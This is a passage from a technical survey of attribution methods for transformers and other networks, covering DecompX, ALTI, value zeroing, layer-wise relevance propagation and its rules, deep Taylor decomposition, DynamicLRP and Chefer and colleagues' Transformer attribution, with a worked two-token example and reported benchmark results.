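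With longer vectors, direction matters too. Suppose a middle state is the sum of (3, 0) from token 1 and (0, 1) from token 2, and the next layer uses only the second entry. Norms assign 75% of the middle state to token 1, and multiplying the maps carries this share forward, although the next layer uses nothing from token 1. No choice of score can prevent this, because the lower layer's score has to be fixed before we know which directions the upper layer uses.

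Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, therefore keep the vectors. They write each state as a sum of parts, one from each input token of the whole network, and pass the parts through every layer separately. If x(j, k) is the part of token j's state that came from input k, the attention block computes

new x(i, k) = x(i, k) + the sum over heads h and tokens j of α^h(i, j) × x(j, k) WV WO,

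and then normalizes each part with the formula above. In effect, every entry of the layer map is now a matrix instead of a number, and the product is exact for the frozen network. At the top, DecompX sends the parts through the classifier as well. Each token then has a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores sum to the classifier's output for that class.

In the example, layer 2 multiplies both parts of token 1's middle state by 0.4 and both parts of token 2's by −0.4. Adding the results for each input gives the frozen network's contributions, 1.04 and −0.52.

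| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Norms, multiplied | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Value zeroing, multiplied | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ALTI, multiplied | undefined | undefined |
| DecompX | 1.04 | −0.52 |

The example has no normalization, so GlobEnc gives the same result as norms. For value zeroing, the table uses the absolute difference, because single numbers have no useful angle between them. ALTI fails in layer 2, where the two contributions of 1.40 and −0.88 are 0.88 and 1.40 away from the output of 0.52. Both distances exceed the output's size, so both scores are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Cancellation this severe is probably rare in states with hundreds of entries.

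Keeping the vectors takes much more memory. For a text of 500 tokens, an ordinary layer map has 250,000 entries. In BERT-base, each entry becomes a vector of 768 numbers, so DecompX has to store 192 million numbers for the same layer.

### The feed-forward block

A nonlinear function can't be applied to each part separately, because the results generally won't add up to the function's output for the whole. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin. If the function turns a number ζ inside the feed-forward block into f(ζ), DecompX multiplies each part of ζ by the slope f(ζ)/ζ, so the parts add up to exactly f(ζ). For ReLU, this is the same as freezing the gate. BERT uses a smooth version of ReLU called GELU, which turns 1 into 0.84, so the slope for ζ = 1 is 0.84.

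The total is therefore right, but the division among the tokens is a convention. Suppose a ReLU receives 3 from token 1 and −1 from token 2, so it outputs 2. The line assigns the tokens 3 and −1, but removing token 1 would lower the output by only 2, from 2 to 0. The method can also miss a token's effect entirely. If the ReLU receives 1 from token 1 and −3 from token 2, it outputs 0, the slope is 0, and both tokens are assigned 0, even though removing token 2 would raise the output to 1.

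The line also mispredicts the effect of small changes. At ζ = 1, its slope is 0.84, while GELU's is 1.08. Modarressi and colleagues assume the function passes through zero and always rises. GELU dips slightly for negative inputs, but they ignore this because the values are small. They considered using a different slope for each part but preferred the simpler rule.

The constants in each layer also need a convention, because they do not come from any token. DecompX divides each constant vector b among the tokens in proportion to |b · v|, where v is a token's part, so long parts aligned with b receive most of it. Including the constants this way hardly affected the method's test results, and the method did slightly better without them on three of four datasets.

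### Tests on BERT and similar models

The first tests compared norms with human judgments. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation system and used its attention to match each English word to a German one. Measured against alignments made by people, the best layer's error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norms. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Norms therefore produce matches closer to those people make, but this does not show that they are more faithful to the model's computation.

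In GlobEnc's main test, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks, multiplied each method's scores across layers, and computed the rank correlation between the results and a reference, the gradient times the input. The tasks were classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and judging whether a post is hate speech (HateXplain).

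| Layer map | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal residual (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms with residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

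Most of the improvement comes from using norms and measuring the residual connection. Oddly, the map in the fifth row covers more of the attention block but gives a far worse result. This suggests that a map can be exact for one block and still mislead if the next block reverses part of what that block did. A few large entries may also dominate the norms after the first normalization, as the criticism behind ALTI would predict.

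Ferrando and colleagues instead measured comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing up to 50% of the tokens, highest-scored first. For BERT on SST-2, it was 0.07 for rollout, 0.17 for GlobEnc and 0.32 for ALTI. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a blank input to the real one, reached 0.22. ALTI had the largest drop on all four datasets, including long film and restaurant reviews. To find out why, they compared norms with distances, using Euclidean length for both. On SST-2, norms scored 0.13 and distances 0.30, so most of the gain came from taking direction into account and little from changing how length is measured. ALTI's explanations also varied less than gradient explanations across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

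Value zeroing did best in a different test. Mohebbi and colleagues used sentences where one word decides the form of another. For example, "pictures" decides between "do" and "does" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne." They hid the verb and checked which words BERT used to fill the gap. In individual layers, value zeroing pointed to the deciding word more than the other layer maps, while raw attention did worse than random scores. They also blanked out one word at a time and compared the effect with each method's scores multiplied across all layers. In the fine-tuned model, the rank correlation was 0.31 for value zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI, 0.14 for norms without the residual connection and −0.09 for GlobEnc.

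Even the best of these correlations is low, and GlobEnc's is far below the 0.77 it reached against gradients. Both the tasks and the references differ, and each method did best on the test its developers chose. Modarressi and colleagues later found that value zeroing combined with rollout did poorly when they masked many tokens at once. They attribute the discrepancy to the blank-out test, which can miss words that reinforce each other, such as "great and amusing" in a film review. They also acknowledge that they set up their models differently.

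The DecompX paper replaced the highest-scored tokens with a mask token, varied the proportion of text masked, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. It also added QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
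| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX clearly outperforms the other methods. On SST-2, keeping only the 10% of tokens it scored highest lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for the next best vector method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

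Carrying vectors between layers explains only part of DecompX's advantage. The fairest test of its effect compares DecompX without the classifier to the version of GlobEnc that includes feed-forward blocks, because both reduce their vectors to norms and differ mainly in when they do it. Delaying the reduction until the end improves results on three datasets and worsens them on SST-2. Without the classifier, DecompX also falls behind ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain. Most of the gain on those two datasets comes from the classifier, which provides a direction along which to measure each vector, so the measurement has a sign. A method that has already reduced its vectors to norms cannot use that direction.

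### Information-flow routes in large language models

These tests used fairly small models that read a whole text at once. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) applies ALTI's score to models that generate text, but does not multiply the layer maps. The method starts from the state that predicts the next token and scores every vector that went into it. There is one vector for each combination of head and token, one for the feed-forward block and one for each residual connection. The method keeps the connections whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, and repeats this for each state it reaches. The result is a graph of the important connections for one prediction.

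The threshold applies to each connection separately. Two successive connections with shares of 0.05 both stay in the graph, even though multiplying their shares would give the path only 0.25% of the output. Many small connections may disappear even if their total is substantial. Because the graph uses ALTI's score, a head that suppresses a wrong answer can also drop out.

Ferrando and Voita checked the routes against activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal value with the one from a contrasting prompt and record how the output changes. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the routes contained most of the attention heads that patching had found, along with others that were active for almost any prompt. Subtracting the results for a contrasting prompt removed these general heads. Finding the routes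 for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. Agreement with patching is good evidence for the heads that both methods find, but it cannot confirm those that appear only in the routes.

They also argue that patching depends too much on the chosen contrast. In another task, the model has to complete a date range with a later year. The original researchers contrasted ordinary starting years with years ending in 01, but the same heads were important for both, since the model still has to avoid 00. With years ending in 00, the heads for comparing numbers became less important, as expected.

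The speed makes it practical to look for general patterns. Ferrando and Voita recorded the scores of all heads and feed-forward blocks in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 over 1,000 sentences. The pattern of scores depended strongly on whether a token began a word or continued one. Function words such as prepositions had their own typical patterns, while the patterns for nouns and verbs largely overlapped. Some heads were active mainly for computer code or for particular languages.

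Other researchers have used both kinds of map. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) adapts norms and value zeroing to speech recognition. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, uses information-flow routes alongside patching because the routes do not require carefully matched pairs of prompts. Its main findings held under both methods, though the routes tended to select larger and less specific sets of components.

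More recent work has used the two basic ideas separately. The corrected rollout of Herasimchyk and colleagues (2026) uses only the vectors' sizes, while Golden's frozen matrices (2025) keep the full vectors, as DecompX does. Neither study tested whether its method faithfully divides credit among the tokens of a given sentence.

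## Layer-wise relevance propagation

DecompX follows each input's contribution upward until it reaches the classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works in the opposite direction, dividing one output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the result is usually a heatmap. Pixels get positive relevance if they support the chosen class and negative relevance if they count against it. The method needs only a trained network, so nobody has to mark the important regions of images beforehand.

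### Splitting the score

Let a(j) be the activation of unit j, which is the number it outputs, and let w(k, j) be the weight that connects it to unit k in the next layer up. Unit j contributes

z(k, j) = w(k, j) × a(j)

to unit k, and z(k) is the sum of all the contributions to unit k. If unit k has relevance R(k), the basic rule, or LRP-0, gives unit j

R(j) = the sum over k of z(k, j) / z(k) × R(k).

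The relevance of the top layer is the score of the class one wants to explain. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) uses the score before softmax turns it into a probability. One can also start from a class the network did not choose, to find which parts of the input support it.

The shares of R(k) add up to R(k), so the total relevance is the same at every layer, a property called conservation. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this requirement rather than by any one formula, but they show that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. If a unit receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, its value is 2. The basic rule splits a relevance of 2 into 3 and −1. Splitting it in proportion to the inputs' absolute values gives 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2, but the second input then appears to support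 a value that it reduced.

Relevance usually passes through an activation function such as ReLU unchanged. In max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, all the relevance goes to that value. Products of two units need a separate convention. They are common in LSTMs, recurrent networks that multiply each signal by a gate between 0 and 1. Samek and colleagues describe three options: give all the relevance to the signal, give half to each, or divide it in proportion to their values. Giving it all to the signal treats the gate as a fixed weight, as freezing does. This option did best in experiments on standard LSTMs by some of LRP's developers. The products in attention have their own relevance rules.

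With attention frozen, the two-token example is a linear network and the basic rule applies directly. Output token 1 has a relevance of 0.52. It receives 1.40 from middle token 1 and −0.88 from middle token 2. These add up to 0.52, so they are the middle tokens' relevances. Middle token 1's value of 3.5 came from 3.0 for input 1 and 0.5 for input 2, so its relevance of 1.40 splits into 1.20 and 0.20. Middle token 2's value of 2.2 came from 0.4 for input 1 and 1.8 for input 2, so its relevance of −0.88 splits into −0.16 and −0.72. Input 1 therefore gets 1.20 − 0.16 = 1.04 and input 2 gets 0.20 − 0.72 = −0.52, which are the frozen network's exact contributions.

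### One step as a matrix

The layer map for the basic rule has the entries

P(k, j) = z(k, j) / z(k).

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use such matrices to write the whole method as a product, just as the chain rule gives a gradient as a product of derivatives. If r is the row of relevances at the output, the relevances of the inputs are

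r × PL × … × P2 × P1.

Every row of P sums to 1, which is conservation in matrix form. (Binder and colleagues use the transposed matrix, so their columns sum to 1.) In the example,

P1 = [[0.857, 0.143], [0.182, 0.818]] and the first row of P2 is [2.692, −1.692].

The first row of the product P2P1 is [2, −1]. Multiplying it by the score of 0.52 gives 1.04 and −0.52 again.

The entries depend on the activations as well as the weights, so a network has different layer maps for every input. The entries can also be negative or larger than 1, so the matrices are not row-stochastic and their products can grow with depth.

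Rollout's matrices also have rows that sum to 1, but LRP includes the weights that rollout leaves out, and LRP's scores sum to the output being explained instead of to 1. In the example, the value weight of −1 produces the entry of −1.692. LRP also starts from a chosen class, although the choice hardly matters with some rules. Under the z-plus rule, described below, the heatmaps for an image classifier's two most likely classes can rank the pixels almost identically.

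### Rules for negative contributions

The basic rule treats positive and negative contributions alike. The other common rules weight the two differently or make the division more stable. In the table, z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative contributions, and z⁺(k) and z⁻(k) are their sums at unit k.

| Rule | Share of R(k) that goes to unit j |
|---|---|
| Basic | z(k, j) / z(k) |
| Epsilon | z(k, j) / (z(k) + ε × sign of z(k)) |
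| Gamma | (z(k, j) + γ × z⁺(k, j)) / (z(k) + γ × z⁺(k)) |
| z-plus | z⁺(k, j) / z⁺(k) |
| Alpha-beta | α × z⁺(k, j) / z⁺(k) − β × z⁻(k, j) / z⁻(k), with α − β = 1 |

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator's magnitude so that it cannot be zero. This absorbs some relevance, especially at units whose contributions nearly cancel. The gamma rule boosts positive contributions and keeps the negative ones. As γ grows, it approaches the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 also gives the z-plus rule.

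Using M1 and M2 from the two-token example as the weights, the rules give:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.04 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.44 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 0.52 |
| z-plus | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.59 | −0.55 | 1.04 |
| Alpha-beta with repair | 0.80 | −0.28 | 0.52 |

Only middle token 1 contributes positively to the output, so the z-plus rule assigns it the full 0.52 and then splits that score between the inputs into 0.45 and 0.07. The rule conserves the score, but it gives input 2 a positive share because it ignores the path through which input 2 lowers the output.

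The ordinary alpha-beta rule doubles the total relevance in layer 1 because every contribution there is positive. The rule sends twice the relevance to the positive contributions and needs negative ones to subtract the excess. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the rule conserves relevance only if every unit receives contributions of both signs, an assumption that its users rarely state. They fix this by dividing a unit's relevance in proportion to the sizes of its contributions when those all have the same sign.

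### Different rules at different depths

LRP users often apply different rules to different layers. For image classifiers, Samek and colleagues suggest using the basic rule only at the top, epsilon in the fully connected layers near the output, and gamma or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers below, which combine small neighbourhoods of pixels. They argue that the positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to separate in these lower layers, and that favouring positive contributions gives a more useful picture of a group of pixels. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* similarly uses epsilon (ε = 1) in the classification layer and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers for images of tissue.

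The pixel layer needs a different rule. Under the basic rule, a pixel with a value of 0 contributes nothing and gets no relevance, even if the network recognizes an object by its black outline. The z^B rule measures each pixel from one end of its allowed range. For a positive weight, the contribution is the weight times the pixel's height above the lowest value. For a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance below the highest value, so a black pixel can be relevant. Two simpler rules ignore the input values. The w² rule splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights, and the flat rule splits it equally.

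The best combination of rules varies by network. Samek and colleagues report that epsilon works well throughout a text classifier, while z-plus worked best for the image part of a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes. They suggest trying several combinations and keeping the one that does best on a test of explanation quality. This is a sensible way to choose, but the chosen combination's score on that test is no longer independent evidence that LRP is faithful, because the combination was selected for scoring well.

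They also examined which words the question-answering network relied on. For questions about whether two objects have the same shape, "shape" was among LRP's three highest-scored words 5,534 times, more often than any other word. Gradient times input most often selected "object", "the" and "thing". LRP's results look more sensible, but the count does not measure the effect of removing those words.

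### Deep Taylor decomposition

With so many rules available, some principle for choosing among them would be useful. The usual justification is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2017. It builds on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its slopes there:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + the sum over j of (slope of f in direction j at x̃) × (xj − x̃j).

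If the function is zero at the reference point x̃, called a root point, the terms of the sum divide f(x) among the inputs. Samek and colleagues explain that this works badly for an entire deep network because there are many root points, few of them are close to the input or resemble real data, and its gradients are noisy.

Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion for each unit. It treats the relevance of unit k as

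R(k) = a(k) × c(k),

and holds c(k) constant. A ReLU unit is linear while it is active, so the expansion is exact for this simplified relevance function. Different root points then give different rules.

Consider again the unit that receives 3 and −1. Let its inputs be 3 and 1 and its weights 1 and −1, and set c(k) to 1. The unit is on the edge between active and inactive wherever its two inputs are equal, so any such point can serve as a root:

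| Root point | Relevance of input 1 | Relevance of input 2 | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | −1 | basic |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | z-plus |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | w² |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2 | none of the above |

All four divisions conserve the relevance of 2. The theory can rule out some root points, for instance by requiring them to stay within the range of possible activations, which is how its developers derived the z^B rule for pixels. The developers also prefer roots close to the actual input, which would explain why gamma gives cleaner heatmaps than the basic rule, whose root is at the origin. But closeness cannot be the deciding principle, because in this example the nearest root, (2, 2), gives the inputs equal credit even though one raised the unit's value and the other lowered it.

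*A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows that adding layers does not remove this freedom. To continue the decomposition downward, one must expand the relevance of a unit in the layer below, and that relevance already depends on the root point chosen above. If the upper root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, it drops out of the derivative, and the method reduces to the network's gradient times the difference between the input and the lowest root point, or gradient times input when that root is zero. If the root moves with the input, its movement affects the derivative, and one can justify any explanation by choosing how the root moves. The theory also requires the roots to lie in the same linear region as the input, but Sixt and Landgraf found that in trained networks they did not.

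The usual defence is that c(k) is nearly constant because any single activation has little effect on it. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this effect. This argument is informal and does not answer the objection that the user picks the root. Deep Taylor decomposition seems best understood as a way to describe rules and design new ones, not as evidence that a given heatmap is right.

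### When LRP equals gradient times input

For the basic rule in a ReLU network, c(k) really is constant as long as no gate switches. Substituting R(k) = a(k) × c(k) into the rule gives

R(j) = a(j) × the sum over k of w(k, j) × a(k) / z(k) × c(k).

The fraction a(k) / z(k) is the frozen ReLU gate, 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The multiplier of a(j) is therefore the sum of w(k, j) × c(k) over the active units, which is how the chain rule computes a gradient. At the input layer, each input's relevance is its value times the gradient of the score.

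Ancona and colleagues showed this equality in 2018 in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks*. Gibaru and Nyiri state the conditions more fully:

- Every unit is linear, a ReLU or a max-pooling unit.
- The basic rule applies throughout, with no epsilon, and max-pooling passes its relevance to the winner.
- No linear hidden unit has a value of exactly zero, and the input is not at a point where a ReLU or max-pooling unit is about to switch.
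- The denominator z(k) includes the unit's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs.

The equality still holds with biases if the denominator includes them, but the biases then receive part of the score. The inputs' relevances add up to the whole score only when the biases' shares sum to zero, as they do in a network without biases. If an implementation leaves the biases out of the denominator, the equality generally fails.

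The equality between the basic rule and gradient times input also fails for most modern networks. The image classifier ConvNeXt-Tiny, for example, uses GELU and normalization, which LRP holds fixed but the gradient differentiates through. On 200 photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the two methods. They then blurred square patches of each image, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves, where larger is better. The basic rule scored 0.216 and gradient times input 0.063, so departing from the gradient improved the explanation.

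VGG-16, an older image classifier built from ReLU and max-pooling units, satisfies the conditions. On this network, the basic rule scored 0.053, compared with 0.431 for z-plus and −0.001 for random scores. Its heatmap alternated between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, so the values largely cancelled within each patch. The basic rule divides the frozen network's score correctly among pixels and biases, but it barely predicts the effect of removing patches. Z-plus predicts this much better, even though it ignores negative contributions. As Gibaru and Nyiri note, the test favours smooth maps that cover the whole object, so it may exaggerate the gap.

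### Relevance as a transport problem

Bach and colleagues acknowledged that their constraints did not define an objective with a single best solution. Gibaru and Nyiri offer such an objective. They treat relevance as a flow that starts at the chosen output and ends at the inputs and biases. Each hidden unit must pass on exactly what it receives, and the total must equal the output score. Among all flows that satisfy these constraints, the method selects the one whose proportions are closest to those in which lower units feed each higher unit during the forward pass.

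The measure of closeness is relative entropy, which for two ordinary probability distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. For a given reference, the problem has exactly one solution, with zero relative entropy. Using the positive contributions as the reference gives the z-plus rule, weighting the positive and negative contributions separately gives the alpha-beta rule, and using the signed contributions unchanged gives the basic rule.

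The basic rule takes extra work because relative entropy is not meant for negative proportions. Suppose the reference proportions are 2 and −1. Under a naive extension of the formula, their relative entropy is 0, but that of the split 2/3 and 1/3 is about −1.10, so minimizing it would select the wrong split. Gibaru and Nyiri prevent this by comparing absolute values and adding a separate condition on the signs.

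The derivation gives conservation a stronger justification, but the minimum is always zero, so the solution just copies the reference proportions, as the rule already did. The user still has to choose the reference, and that choice distinguishes the rules from one another. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem does not select a reference or guarantee faithfulness.

The same framework leads to a new method, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the whole flow with the reference instead of comparing proportions at each unit. Suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP follows the last layer's proportions and sends 4 through the first unit and 1 through the second. Sinkhorn propagation balances the proportions in both layers and sends 3.33 and 1.67.

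However, this balance depends on how one writes the network. Multiplying the first unit's value by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the flow through that unit from 3.33 to 4.29, while LRP still sends 4. Neither of the new method's two versions is a practical improvement over z-plus so far. On VGG-16, the first scored 0.329 in the patch-blurring test, below the 0.431 for z-plus, and took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16. The second, which starts from the z-plus flow and adds negative contributions, scored 0.427 but took 93 seconds.

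### Biases and small denominators

Conservation guarantees less in practice than the formula suggests, because a bias contributes to its unit without coming from any input. One option is to treat the bias as an extra input with a value of 1 and let it keep its share of the relevance, but then the heatmap no longer adds up to the score. In VGG-16, biases kept an average of 92% of the score under the basic rule, 16% under z-plus and 32% under the repaired alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). Another option is to divide the bias equally among the unit's inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in a linear example. The total is then correct, but some of the relevance assigned to the inputs comes from the bias.

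Further losses occur in networks whose units can be negative. A residual connection may add two negative numbers, which leaves z-plus with no positive contribution to receive the relevance. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri found that z-plus lost a median of 45% of the score in this way. Their repaired rules conserved the score, but individual values could still be large. With α = 2 and β = 1, the absolute relevances of the inputs totaled 21 times the score. Each layer can multiply the absolute total by as much as α + β = 3, while positive and negative values cancel so that the signed sum still equals the score.

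Small denominators can also produce extreme values. Suppose a unit receives 10 and −9.9, so its value is 0.1. If its relevance is 1, the basic rule gives its inputs 100 and −99. If the layers above also use the basic rule and all units are ReLUs, the unit's relevance shrinks with its value, so the shares stay near 10c(k) and −9.9c(k). Mixing rules can remove this protection. If the layer above uses z-plus and this unit makes the only positive contribution to a unit there, it receives all of that unit's relevance, however small its own value. An epsilon of 0.1 would reduce the shares of 100 and −99 to 50 and −49.5, but half the relevance would be lost.

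The gamma rule has a similar weakness. A unit that receives 1 and −2 has a value of −1, but with γ = 1 the rule's denominator is 2 − 2 = 0. This is a problem at residual sums and GELU units, which can carry relevance when their values are negative, but not at a ReLU unit, which would be inactive and have no relevance to pass on. To bound the scores, Binder and colleagues require γ to exceed 1 and the negative contributions to total less than √γ times the positive ones, which is ten times when γ = 100.

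Even without division by zero, the basic rule's output can jump. When the unit that receives 10 and −9.9 turns off, shares of nearly 10c(k) and −10c(k) drop to zero at once, although the unit's value barely changes. Gibaru and Nyiri added tiny random noise to 40 photographs and ran them through VGG-16. The basic rule's heatmaps changed by 1.5%, while those of z-plus and the repaired alpha-beta rules changed by about 0.1% or less.

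### DynamicLRP

A practical obstacle is that someone has to write a rule for every kind of layer. Existing software usually attaches rules to a network's modules, such as a convolution or an attention block, and new architectures keep adding modules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead attaches rules to the basic operations that make up all modules, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. Its system, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations and applies them to the graph of operations that deep-learning software already records to compute gradients.

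This graph does not store every value LRP needs. LRP uses the values of a and b to divide relevance between the terms of a + b, but the software doesn't keep them because the gradient of the sum is 1 with respect to both. When DynamicLRP reaches such an operation, it postpones the split and continues down the graph until it finds stored values. It then recomputes a and b from them, splits the relevance, and passes the results down the path it has already followed. The running time grows with network size at the same rate as that of ordinary backpropagation.

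Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 models for language, images and audio, including Llama 3.2, Whisper and Mamba. Their rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. The 25 exceptions were of two types, both of which should be easy to add. This is strong evidence that the software can run on many architectures without new code, but it does not show that the explanations are faithful, which they tested separately on four models.

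Two of the models find the answer to a question in a passage of text. The token that the explanation method scored highest lay inside the model's chosen answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. A poor explanation method might also do well on this test, because the models give each token a score for being the start or end of the answer, and residual connections carry much of that score straight back to the same token.

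The image tests are more informative. Lee and Millan Arias ran a similar blurring test on two models. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, a widely used LRP library, and 1.50 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. On a vision transformer, it tied with AttnLRP at 1.46, far ahead of integrated gradients at 0.10. The tie is unsurprising because they had set DynamicLRP's rules to imitate AttnLRP's. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP on the transformer but used more memory, 1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which of two image collections went with which model.

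The addition rule that Lee and Millan Arias propose deserves more scrutiny than the coverage figure. It splits the relevance of a + b in proportion to the absolute sizes of a and b. Bach and colleagues used this kind of split to show that conservation is not enough. In the two-token example, the residual connection contributes 3.5 to output token 1 and attention contributes −2.98. Splitting by absolute size gives both a positive share of their sum, 0.52. Propagating these shares to the inputs with attention frozen gives 0.40 to input 1 and 0.12 to input 2. The scores add up to the output, but they don't show the negative effect of input 2.

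## Weighting attention maps by gradient and relevance

Rollout gives the same scores for every class, and LRP often nearly does. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020; published at CVPR 2021) combines the two into a method whose scores depend on the class. The method, usually called Transformer attribution, multiplies layer maps as rollout does, but builds each map from the relevance and gradients of the attention weights for the chosen class.

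### From attention weights to a layer map

The method has five steps:

1. Run LRP down from the chosen class, starting with a relevance of 1, so that every attention weight receives a relevance.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight. The gradient is positive if a larger weight would raise the score.
3. In each head, multiply the relevance and gradient matrices entry by entry and set negative results to zero.
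4. Average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
5. Multiply the maps of all blocks and read off the row for the CLS token.

The map for block b is therefore

M(b) = I + the mean over heads of (∇A(b) ⊙ R(b))⁺,

where ∇A is the gradient, R is the relevance and ⁺ keeps the positive part. The relevance brings in the parts of the network that attention weights leave out, such as the value vectors, and the gradient makes the result depend on the class.

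Chefer and colleagues number the blocks from the output, so block 1 is the last one in the network. Their product, M(1) × M(2) × … × M(B), therefore has the last block's map on the left, as in rollout. Applying the formula with the usual numbering would multiply the maps in the wrong order. In the two-token example, this would change rollout's score for input 1 from 0.62 to 0.66.

### Two repairs to relevance

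Ordinary LRP rules divide relevance among inputs that the network multiplies by fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies and adds pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and each operation causes a problem for these rules.

Attention multiplies weights by value vectors. If y = a × v and y has relevance R, the rule that Chefer and colleagues start from assigns the full R to both a and v, because y is proportional to each, so the total becomes 2R. They prove that matrix multiplication doubles the total in the same way.

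When a residual connection adds two quantities, the total relevance is correct, but its parts can be very large. In the paper's example, the two branches contribute e^a and 1 − e^a, which sum to 1. For a = 5, a relevance of 1 splits into 148.4 and −147.4.

One normalization addresses both problems. Let S be the total relevance to divide, and let Su and Sv be the totals that the rule gives to the two branches. The method rescales the first branch so that its total becomes

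S × |Su| / (|Su| + |Sv|),

and treats the second branch likewise. The new totals add up to S, and neither is negative if S is positive. For a matrix product, Su and Sv both equal S, so each side gets half. In the residual example, 148.4 and −147.4 become 0.502 and 0.498.

The normalization that provides this stability also removes the sign of each contribution. In layer 2 of the two-token example, the residual connection contributes 3.5 to the output and attention contributes −2.98. Splitting a relevance of 1 in proportion to these contributions gives 6.73 and −5.73, which the normalization turns into 0.54 and 0.46. DynamicLRP's addition rule gives the same split. Only the gradient can still show that attention lowered the output.

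The normalization also limits only each branch's total relevance. Suppose a residual connection adds (100, −99) to (−99, 100), and each of the two sums has a relevance of 1. The relevances in each branch already total 1, so the normalization doesn't change them, and the individual values remain 100 and −99.

### Tests on images

Chefer and colleagues compared the method with several baselines on ViT-Base, a vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Raw attention uses only the last block's attention weights. Partial LRP uses the relevance of those weights and does not propagate it back to the input. Their version of Grad-CAM treats the heads of the last attention layer as feature maps.

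In the segmentation test, they compared heatmaps with the outlines of objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels on the correct side of the outline. Average precision measures how well the scores separate object from background over all thresholds. Overlap is the area shared by the heatmap and the object, divided by their combined area. In the removal test, they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve. All figures are percentages, and higher is better in every column except the last.

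| Method | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Overlap | Lowest-scored removed first | Highest-scored removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 | 41.52 | 34.06 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 | 43.49 | 41.94 |
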